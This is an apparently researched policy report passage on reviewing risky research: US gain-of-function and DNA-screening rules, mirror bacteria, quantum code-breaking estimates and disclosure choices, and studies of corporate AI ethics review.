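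The American Society for Microbiology, by contrast, thinks the banned categories are so broad that ending the work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer would rather the government paid for safer facilities and better training. Counting refused projects won't settle this argument, because a refusal may have stopped either a dangerous experiment or a useful vaccine study.

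The system was still coming into force in late 2026. The federal review body was due by 18 October and agency guidance by 17 November, and institutions had until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps NIH-flagged work on hold until both the guidance and the federal body exist.

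### Companies outside the rules

These requirements depend on federal funding. A start-up funded by venture capital that has never had an NIH grant doesn't need a biosafety committee under the guidelines, although some companies set one up anyway. The July policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funds to follow its procedures, and warned that those that don't may find it harder to win federal grants and contracts later. That warning will matter mainly to companies that hope to sell to the government.

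Federal rules still apply to anyone who holds pathogens listed as especially dangerous. Britain and the European Union go further and regulate contained work with genetically modified organisms, regardless of who funds it.

A company with some federal funding, by contrast, has to check all its life sciences research, including privately funded projects, and report each year any that could be dangerous. Baer calls this broad scope one of the policy's most consequential features. A small grant could therefore bring a company's whole programme under review, which gives a firm with research it would rather not disclose a reason not to apply.

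The government accepts that it would need a new law to stop dangerous research at every American institution, and it has asked a working group to look at private research.

### Checks after the plan is made

Biologists often order DNA from specialist companies, so the supplier can review a project after it has been designed. The supplier compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. The supplier has a financial interest in the sale but, unlike a university committee or a product team, has no stake in the experiment.

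Suppliers of synthetic DNA first screened orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to the early 2000s, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA and companies started looking for ways to prevent misuse. In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told agencies to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. The Trump administration dropped the framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one.

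While that was pending, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and former officials in an open letter asking for compulsory screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates the letter to 3 June. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that screening puts most of its cost on DNA suppliers and very little on AI developers, which may partly explain why the developers support it.

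The new policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, explains the main changes. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must use screening software tested by NIST, the government's standards agency. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, and a new machine will normally have to refuse any job that approved software hasn't cleared. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

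*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports reactions that *Science* gathered from American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but would add a great deal of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the machines already in laboratories, since manufacturers don't have to take them back, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

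Private buyers are again exempt. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private buyers may screen everyone for convenience, but NTI points out that one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for selling into the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That may be right for suppliers that want American customers, but ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, and many of those may not need American customers.

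Screening software also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025 researchers showed, in computer tests only, that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it. Companies had shipped fixes before the research was published, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times.

Student projects get a more continuous check. iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, attracts roughly 300 to 400 teams a year, mostly of university students, who spend several months designing and building an engineered organism. Teams may freely use organisms and parts on a low-risk list, but they need permission from iGEM's safety reviewers before using anything else. They must also describe their risks and precautions on a safety form, and they may not release modified organisms outside the laboratory. iGEM can disqualify a team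 that breaks the rules, which is a simpler sanction than most company review teams have.

Developers of biological design models can act earlier still. These AI models are trained on DNA or protein sequences and are much more specialised than the chatbots that AI companies test against biological-risk thresholds. In 2024 NTI found that very few safeguards existed for them. It recommended protections built into the models and managed access, which gives users different levels of access according to their needs.

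Leaving hazardous data out of training is a safeguard of the first kind. The Arc Institute and its partners excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model they released in 2025. As intended, the model performs poorly on those viruses, but this also makes it less useful to people who study them for good reasons. Because the developers published the weights, other people can train the model further, so the exclusion makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

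Such models can now design new sequences as well as predict what existing ones do. In August 2026 *Science* published work by Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. AI is also being linked directly to laboratory testing. Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to robotic laboratory equipment and tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds of experiments, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. A biosafety committee that meets once a month will struggle to review each round of such a project. It would have to approve a range of experiments in advance and decide what would require another review.

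### Synberc and mirror bacteria

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (Synberc) opened in 2006 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It was based at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities took part. Unusually, social scientists ran one of its four research programmes, Human Practices, from the start. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, led the programme and worked with Gaymon Bennett, who had trained in theology and anthropology.

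The two men later wrote a book about what went wrong. They had hoped to work with the biologists to think through the research's purposes and dangers while it was still taking shape, instead of commenting on its consequences afterwards. By their account, most of the biologists had little interest, the centre didn't reward them for taking part, and its leaders didn't take security concerns seriously enough. The centre's leaders and its funder's reviewers wanted more practical results, such as safety procedures and policy advice, and were disappointed. By 2011 Rabinow no longer led the programme, and others took it over with a more practical brief.

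The two accounts are largely compatible. The anthropologists wanted to question the aims of the work, while the engineers wanted help carrying it out. Nobody had settled this before the funding arrived, and the anthropologists had no say in which projects went ahead, so the biologists could ignore them without consequence. Other laboratories have had less difficulty with embedded social scientists, so the practice itself may not be to blame.

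The case of mirror bacteria went very differently. Many of life's molecules, such as proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ like left and right gloves. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but a few synthetic biologists were working towards it, partly out of curiosity about how life works and partly because mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs.

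In December 2024, 38 scientists, including immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and synthetic biologists, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. They worried that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. They thought that making one was probably at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it, but they saw no need to stop work on mirror molecules. Kate Adamala, one of the signatories, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up that aim.

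A footnote in the July 2026 policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. This brought mirror organisms, which nobody had built, under a federal funding ban less than two years after a warning about them.

This is about as early as a review can work, and several things made it easier. The critics included people who would have to give up their own research, so nobody could dismiss them as uninformed outsiders. Their objection was specific and left most of the useful science alone. No company or investor was waiting for a product. The mix of disciplines probably helped too, because a chemist who knows how to make mirror molecules may never have considered how an immune system would respond to a whole organism made of them. But the group formed after the research had been under way for years, and no institution had required it.

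The case also does not show that the warning was correct. Testing it would require making the organism, so the scientists had to decide from theory. They judged that irreversible harm would be much worse than losing a line of research.

### Anticipatory governance and safety by design

The mirror bacteria scientists happened to notice the problem in time. The OECD wants governments to make that less a matter of luck, through what it calls anticipatory governance. Its framework for emerging technologies, which ministers have endorsed, has five elements:

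1. Build agreed values into the whole process of innovation.
2. Use foresight and technology assessment to spot problems early.
3. Involve the public and other interested groups from the start, and keep involving them.
4. Write regulation that can adapt as the technology changes.
5. Co-operate across borders, so that a weakly regulated country doesn't undermine the others.

Expert groups convened by the OECD have picked synthetic biology as a priority for putting this into practice. They are concerned about both sudden catastrophes and harms that build up slowly. Existing reviews deal with slow harms badly because no single experiment causes them. The five elements are still very general, and a company could accept all of them without knowing whether to approve a particular microbe.

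Benjamin Trump, a researcher with the US Army Corps of Engineers, argues with Cummings and colleagues (2023) in *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* for safety by design, in which developers deal with safety, security and ethical questions "early and often". Their main example is genetically modified crops. Companies and governments did little to involve the public, and a backlash in the 1990s and early 2000s led to restrictions that, according to the paper, still keep useful crops off the market.

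Part of this case concerns acceptance more than safety. Trump and colleagues want products to be "palatable" to the societies that will use them, and a company can achieve that with a better product or better publicity. They also ask for safety and openness, but a firm that judged its early review by the product's public reception could easily end up paying for publicity instead of improving the product.

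They also describe a problem that their proposal doesn't solve. Genetic engineering has become cheap enough for small companies, schools and amateurs, and much of this work is hard to govern from the top down. Safety by design is voluntary, so careful designers pay for the extra work and careless or malicious ones can ignore it. DNA screening can reach some of those people, but it can't make them consider the risks earlier in a project.

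Engineers can build a "kill switch" into a microbe so that it dies outside the laboratory, but mutations can disable the switch. A cell that loses it may survive where the others die, and its descendants will take over. Adding a second, independent switch makes escape much less likely, but it takes more engineering and usually weakens the organism. Reviewers should check how often cells escape in a population as large as the one the company plans to grow. A rate that is negligible in a flask can produce many survivors in a factory tank, so a biosafety committee that approves the small experiment should review the work again before the company scales it up.

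## What can a quantum computing company review, and when?

A biosafety committee can often tell from the plan for an organism whether it might be dangerous. Reviewers at a quantum computing company learn much less from the plan for a machine, because the hardware is general-purpose. In *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), Microsoft researchers took chemistry and code-breaking as the two typical applications of a large quantum computer.

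Code-breaking is hard to separate from the first useful work in chemistry and materials, as the French company Alice & Bob explains in *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026). Both need billions of operations with error correction running throughout, so a company that refused to build a code-breaking machine would probably have to give up the chemistry too. A company can still decide which uses to pursue, who gets access, what to publish about attacks, and when to warn people who depend on the encryption.

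### What a quantum computer could break

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. The two main kinds are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a related problem and uses much shorter keys. Elliptic curves help protect web traffic, software updates, encrypted messages and electronic passports, and Bitcoin uses them to prove who owns a coin.

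Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through the number 77. When successive powers of 18, for example, are divided by 77, the remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on until they reach 1 at the 30th power, and then they repeat. Halfway there, at the 15th power, the remainder is 43. The numbers on either side of 43 each share a factor with 77: 42 shares 7, and 44 shares 11. Some starting numbers don't work, so you try another. RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, uses numbers 617 digits long. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the pattern's length for a number that size in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could.

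Once two computers share a key, they usually encrypt the data with a different kind of method, such as AES, which quantum computers threaten much less. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that a quantum attack on the 128-bit version of AES would take about 18 billion billion steps, and splitting the steps among many machines helps little.

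However, anyone who records the whole conversation also records the exchange that produced the key, and could use a quantum computer years later to recover the key and read everything. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) gives this as one reason to act now. By December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was warning that adversaries were already collecting traffic to decrypt later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

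The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency NIST adopted its first standards in 2024. The June order gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to protect digital signatures. The extra year makes sense because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but they can't forge signatures until a capable quantum computer exists. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* gives 2035 as the date for full migration. The EU wants critical infrastructure to switch by 2030 (Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*). Britain wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035.

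New equipment for US national security systems must comply from 1 January 2027. The deadline matters because some devices have signature checks built into the hardware, and changing those checks may require replacing the whole device.

The replacements are also fairly new. Two Belgian researchers cracked one candidate, SIKE, in 62 minutes, according to Techzine. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, but urged organisations to make sure they can replace an algorithm quickly.

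### How large a machine?

Physical qubits produce errors far too often for a long calculation, so engineers combine hundreds of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of how large a machine must be to break encryption therefore depend heavily on how good the physical qubits are.

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney cut the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware. He used approximate arithmetic, packed idle qubits more tightly, and accepted a longer calculation. He saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions.

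Other researchers have since changed them. In March 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) put the figure for RSA-2048 at roughly 67,000 to 102,000 qubits made from single atoms, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel. In October, Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at Alice & Bob, lowered it to under 23,000. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google, kept Gidney's cautious assumptions and cut the earlier estimate for elliptic curves almost twentyfold.

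| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, one error per 1,000 operations |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes, or about half that with preparation | The same |
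| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits, in which one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour | The same |

The October figures depend on qubits that go about 100 years without one kind of error. The company's researchers have reported an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the qubits went only about an hour without that error, breaking RSA-2048 would take roughly 45,000 of them. Nobody has a working machine of either size. The largest array of qubits so far holds 6,100 atoms and can't run calculations like these.

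These estimates make it hard to set a review gate by machine size. A company that decided in 2024 to review code-breaking risks when it reached a million qubits would now be planning that review far too late. It would do better to tie the gate to the latest estimate for its own type of hardware, and to make somebody responsible for updating it.

### Uses and access

A company can choose its first big demonstration years before it has the machine. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend that all developers use RSA-2048 as a common test, along with a smaller code-breaking problem that would need about 6,700 cat qubits. They have good reasons, since anyone can check the answer and a machine can't succeed without large-scale error correction. Ordinary computers can already solve the smaller problem, so demonstrating it would give attackers little they don't have. But breaking RSA-2048, even on a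 number published as a challenge, would show that an attack works on encryption many organisations may still be using. Reviewers could reasonably ask whether a chemistry problem would demonstrate the machine's abilities equally well.

A company can control access more easily if it keeps the machine and sells time on it over the internet. It can then check customers and refuse jobs, much as DNA suppliers do. It loses most of that control if it sells the machine, so a plan to sell deserves a review before anyone signs a contract.

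The type of hardware also affects whose keys are at risk first. Babbush and colleagues expect fast machines, such as those built from superconducting circuits, to break an elliptic-curve key in minutes, quickly enough to steal some Bitcoin payments before the network records them. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms run operations 100 to 1,000 times more slowly, so at first they would threaten only keys that have been public for a long time. A company is unlikely to choose its hardware for this reason, but it can use that choice to work out whom to warn first.

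### Google's withheld circuits

In 2025 Gidney found a way to run quantum attacks on elliptic curves with about a tenth of the computing resources. He had published similar work before, because defenders need to know how much computing an attack would take. This time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", he writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). The objection was that if a code-breaking machine arrived soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption in time, so the details could help attackers more than defenders.

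As a compromise, Google published how much computing the attack would require and a proof that the method existed, but not the method itself. Babbush and Neven (2026) say in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google also discussed the work with the US government.

The researchers used a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. They kept the circuit, the list of quantum operations, secret but published a digital fingerprint of it so that they couldn't swap it for another. A program generated 9,000 random tests from the circuit itself, which made it very hard for the researchers to pick easy ones, and checked that the circuit passed. Outsiders could verify that the program had run and how large the circuit was.

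Google released the paper at the end of March 2026. About two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof with better figures than Google's, without any quantum breakthrough (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, which didn't affect its scientific claims. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published circuits that need similar resources to Google's. He had read the Google team's earlier papers, one of which explained a more efficient way to multiply for a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication uses the most resources in the elliptic-curve attack, so he could work out the rest.

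Gidney's colleagues published that multiplication paper after he found the improved attack and only months before the proof. A reviewer who considered the group's papers together might have noticed that one revealed what the other kept secret. But keeping the secret would have meant holding back a general technique with harmless uses, and perhaps the next paper that relied on it.

Gidney now thinks researchers should "just publish openly". He argues that announcing that a result is being kept secret draws more people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because people know it exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten. I find this persuasive while nobody has a machine that could run the attack, because the people who have to replace the encryption need estimates they can check. I would find it less persuasive if such a machine existed and the method could be used the next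 day.

Alice & Bob published its full design in October, with Schrottenloher as a co-author. But realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes Justin Drake, a co-author of the Google paper, as saying that people should assume the best algorithms "will be censored". Anthropic and OpenAI made a choice closer to Google's in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses that AI had found in existing cryptography but withheld the methods.

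A company also has to consider the effects of publishing a warning. Bitcoin's value depends on public confidence, so a careless estimate could hurt holders before any quantum computer can. Google's researchers therefore explained which parts of the system are safe, including the mining of new coins. They also noted that more than 1.7 million bitcoins are secured by an old type of lock that exposes the public key. Owners who have lost their private keys can't move their coins to safety, even if they are warned early.

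### Principles, and what companies disclose

The best-known general guidance is the World Economic Forum's *Quantum Computing Governance Principles* (2022), which the Forum presented as the first set of principles for designing and adopting the technology responsibly. The World Economic Forum organised them under nine themes:

1. Transformative capabilities
2. Access to hardware infrastructure
3. Open innovation
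4. Creating awareness
5. Workforce development and capability-building
6. Cybersecurity
7. Privacy
8. Standardization
9. Sustainability

The list covers most of what a review team might want to discuss, but two of its themes, open innovation and cybersecurity, can conflict. Google's circuits were withheld for cybersecurity reasons, although open innovation was a reason to publish them. A company that adopts the principles still has to decide who settles such disagreements.

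Companies say more about their decisions than about how they make them. Google says it has led the move to post-quantum cryptography since 2016, plans to finish its own migration by 2029, and wants other research teams to disclose attacks as it did. Alice & Bob urges everyone to migrate and wants more people to test the new standards. In their announcements, neither company names a review body or says who could have stopped publication. Gidney doesn't identify the people who objected or say who made the final decision. A Stanford cryptographer and a researcher from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a major cryptocurrency network, co-wrote the paper. People from outside quantum computing therefore contributed, but that isn't the same as having a standing review team with the power to delay the work.

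### Is it too early?

One objection is that today's quantum computers can't do the harm in question. Ethics reviewers would be writing rules for machines whose design, cost and customers nobody knows, and even experts' estimates, like those above, quickly go out of date. Early rules could also burden small companies that may never build a useful machine.

The usual reply, that replacing encryption takes years, is a strong one. Even the faster American timetable allows until 2035 for full migration, and Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline was "way too late". Microsoft expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, though a company's forecast about its own product deserves some scepticism. Gidney puts the chance of a code-breaking machine within years at between 10 and 50 per cent. He made the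 best case for acting anyway in his 2025 paper, where he supported early deadlines because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

The objection therefore fails for encryption, where Collingridge's dilemma hardly applies and waiting only leaves more traffic that could later be decrypted. The objection is much stronger for questions such as who will benefit from drugs designed on quantum computers, or how much energy the machines will use. Reviewers can leave most of those questions until a machine does useful chemistry, but they should look earlier at any contract that gives one customer exclusive use of the machine.

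## Do studies show that internal review changes what gets built?

Studies have not yet shown convincingly that internal review changes what gets built. Researchers have interviewed or surveyed thousands of people who build and review AI products, and some describe products that changed because of a review. But hardly anyone has compared reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones, so it's hard to know how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

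### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of this research. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in industry deal with the risks of AI. This work is usually called "responsible AI" and covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

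The review reports a good deal of progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as part of their job, and those who tested a model for bias usually did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist staff, established testing procedures and documentation that counts towards performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and in 2023 they thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously.

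Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe progress at the design stage, with teams checking training data for bias and asking which groups a system might harm while still deciding what problem to solve. Teams still tend to involve users only after settling the main features.

However, more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work less priority than developing AI. Review teams are understaffed and must fit their tests into product teams' schedules. Leaders often push back when a review would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find this work even harder because they are trying to survive and rarely have anyone whose main job is responsible AI.

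These two sets of findings are compatible, because a company can hire specialists, write the documents and run the tests, and still launch the same product on the same day. Deng and colleagues warn about "symbolic compliance", the adoption of committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing the underlying practice.

The 120 papers are weaker evidence than 120 independent studies would be, because researchers asked similar questions of similar people, mostly in the United States and Europe. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. People who feel ignored at work may also be more willing to talk to a researcher. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject, though a finding that companies neglect this work does not reflect well on their employer.

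Most of the studies also looked at older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict who will repay a loan. Few dealt specifically with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues name developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as places researchers still need to study. Reviewers at these companies may have different experiences from reviewers at a bank.

### What an interview can and can't show

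If a reviewer tells an interviewer that a team dropped a feature after she objected to it, that is good evidence that both things happened. But the team may have been about to drop it anyway because it cost too much, and she can't know what would have happened if she had kept quiet.

Asking people at many companies doesn't solve this problem. A cautious company will probably both fund more reviewers and abandon more risky projects. Companies with more reviewers would then tend to abandon more risky projects even if the reviewers had no effect. The researchers would need to compare companies that are equally cautious but review projects differently, and it's very hard to measure caution separately from review.

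Interviews are much better at showing how a review gets stuck. Hadley and colleagues' study of algorithm review boards, one of the 161, found that some boards had no power to stop a project, though it couldn't show whether boards prevent harm. Someone designing a review process can use this information even without knowing how much difference the process will make.

### How ethics staff get products changed

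In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) report on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies. The study is unusually helpful here because it separates whether these staff had managed to establish regular procedures from whether the procedures changed what the companies released.

At several companies, the review procedures had clearly become established. Reviews before release often began as optional, with ethics staff pressing product teams to take part, and became compulsory once leaders backed them. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked.

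The products changed much less. Ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixes get in other people's way much more often than measurements do. One team added a fairness measure to the company's standard testing system, but a team member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another interviewee had three months to work on a major product before launch and was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think", even though that company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

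Twelve of the 26 interviewees said they had little insight into how product teams reached final decisions, or that ethics was only one of many things the teams weighed. If ethics staff often don't know why a product did or didn't change, researchers can't find out by asking them, which is a serious problem for all interview research of this kind.

The gap between these companies' procedures and their products is another example of decoupling. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) distinguish two forms of it in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Sometimes staff don't follow the policy, as when a company promises to review every product but reviews only a few. In other cases staff follow the policy but it has little effect on the result, as when a company reviews every product and then launches them all as planned.

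The latter kind of decoupling is harder to detect, because an auditor who counts completed reviews will find nothing wrong. Ali and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that it is more common where results are hard to measure, and prevented harms are especially hard to measure.

The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed sometimes got a product changed, mostly by arguing that the law required the change or that it would make the product better. The legal argument was more effective. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer who says that regulation requires something can override any amount of disagreement from executives. The quality argument works well for problems such as a chatbot that makes things up, since customers dislike that too.

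Product teams also gave ethics staff more freedom to make changes during a crisis, such as when a problem had reached the press or an election was coming. That freedom didn't last, but some of the fixes became permanent projects.

A problem that doesn't fit any of these categories is unlikely to be fixed. One manager said that if there is no legal risk and the fix would make the product perform worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Problems that affect few users are also hard to raise. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance from the team that owned the product, because local civic content was too small a share of the total to affect the team's main targets.

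After refusals like these, some of the ethics staff interviewed asked for less because they expected the product team to say no. One knew that product teams usually thought about ethics at the very end, and so concentrated on fixes that were still possible then and spent little time recommending new data. The timing of a review therefore affects what reviewers recommend, as well as whether anyone listens. A company's log of objections would make its reviewers look more successful than they are, because it would leave out the requests they had given up making.

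In the study's clearest example of a changed product, an ethics team and a product team compromised. The ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team kept the product's ability to handle them, which it saw as an important selling point, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. This suggests that review can change secondary parts of a product while leaving its main purpose alone, although the example comes from one person's account.

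These interviews took place before the EU's AI Act became law. If legal arguments work best, reviewers at companies the Act covers should have more influence now than reviewers had in 2023. But the same study found that a focus on compliance can draw staff away from other work, and some interviewees complained that it had displaced efforts to explain systems to users and give them more control.

### Who thinks they're in charge?

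Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but had trouble getting recommendations acted on. Companies rewarded staff for launching products, and ethics work could delay a launch. Staff also had to show results in numbers, which is difficult for ethics work. Frequent reorganisations could suddenly end relationships with product teams that reviewers had spent months building.

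As a result, people who raised concerns took on a lot of personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. They had to persuade colleagues through personal relationships because their companies had given them little authority. In a study published a year later, Ahlawat and colleagues found more formal procedures but much the same lack of authority. The difference might be a sign of progress, or the two studies may have reached people at different companies.

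Both studies describe product managers as the people who make the final decision, but most of the 25 product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was dealing with ethics. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

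Ethics staff tend to think that the product manager decides, while the product manager thinks that senior leaders or the ethics specialists decide. In a company like this, an objection could pass from person to person without reaching anyone who believes it's their job to settle it. That is a good reason to name the person who must decide on each project, even if we don't know how often reviews succeed.

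Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. About 80 per cent said they had taken at least one of eight steps to use generative AI responsibly. The most common was protecting private data, at 47 per cent. Only 25 per cent had audited an AI tool, and 14 per cent had tested one by attacking it.

People who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices, as were those whose companies had a set of principles or a policy on generative AI. Clear incentives were associated with the more demanding practices, such as audits, but not significantly with protecting data or documenting how a system works. This fits the idea that people can do small things alone but need their company's support for anything that takes a team.

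The paper's summary says that some practices became up to fourteen times more likely, which is misleading because the figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 5 per cent of people at companies without a policy test their AI tools by attacking them. Their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the reported ratio of 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43 per cent, which is about nine times the starting figure. If the starting figure were 20 per cent, the same ratio would give 78 per cent, which is only about four times as high.

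A larger problem is that each respondent described both the company's policies and their own behaviour. Someone who tests AI systems is much more likely to have heard of the company's AI policy than someone in marketing, and nearly a quarter of the respondents worked in product marketing. Respondents may also exaggerate how responsible they are. The survey included people who only used AI tools at work, as well as those who put AI into products.

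The eight practices did not include delaying a product, changing its purpose or dropping it. The survey therefore gives modest support to the idea that leaders influence how carefully staff work, but it can't show that careful staff build different things. Google funded the research.

### Choosing between ideas

In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied a much earlier point, when a company is deciding which of several ideas to pursue. Fifteen professionals with experience of AI projects, including designers, data scientists, engineers and business strategists, joined 90-minute online workshops in four teams. Each team pretended to work for an educational technology company with 120 employees and considered the same six ideas. The researchers advertised the workshops as a chance to try a tool for picking good ideas, and didn't mention ethics.

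Each idea came with a one-page card that named who would pay for the system, who would use it and who else it would affect. Participants rated the idea alone on 15 questions about whether people would want it, whether the company could build it and whether it could afford to. The researchers mixed questions about harm in with the commercial ones. The team then discussed the ratings and placed the idea on a grid of risk against benefit.

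All four teams put the same two ideas in the worst corner of the grid. One would grade teachers using classroom cameras, test scores and student evaluations, and help school districts decide whom to lay off. The other would watch students' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teams generally preferred a career adviser and a programming assistant that answers questions without giving away the solution.

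Ethical concerns mattered in these discussions. Participants thought school administrators might benefit considerably from the teacher-grading system, but they rejected it mainly because of its effects on teachers, who would neither use it nor pay for it. The card probably helped them consider teachers, since it listed them as people affected. The teams agreed quickly about risks but argued much longer about benefits, often because they couldn't agree whose benefit counted.

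Participants also tried to improve the weaker ideas. One suggested that a system for marking high-school essays could show teachers example essays for comparison instead of giving a score. Changing the system's purpose took a few minutes of conversation and didn't require throwing any work away, which is an important advantage of early review.

It's much less clear that the method made the difference. A database of AI incidents inspired the risky ideas, so the worst ones may have been easy to spot. No team discussed the same six ideas without the cards and questions. Such a team might well have rejected the exam monitor too, since participants also thought it would be expensive and technically unreliable. The participants had never worked together, most knew little about educational technology, and nobody's bonus depended on the outcome.

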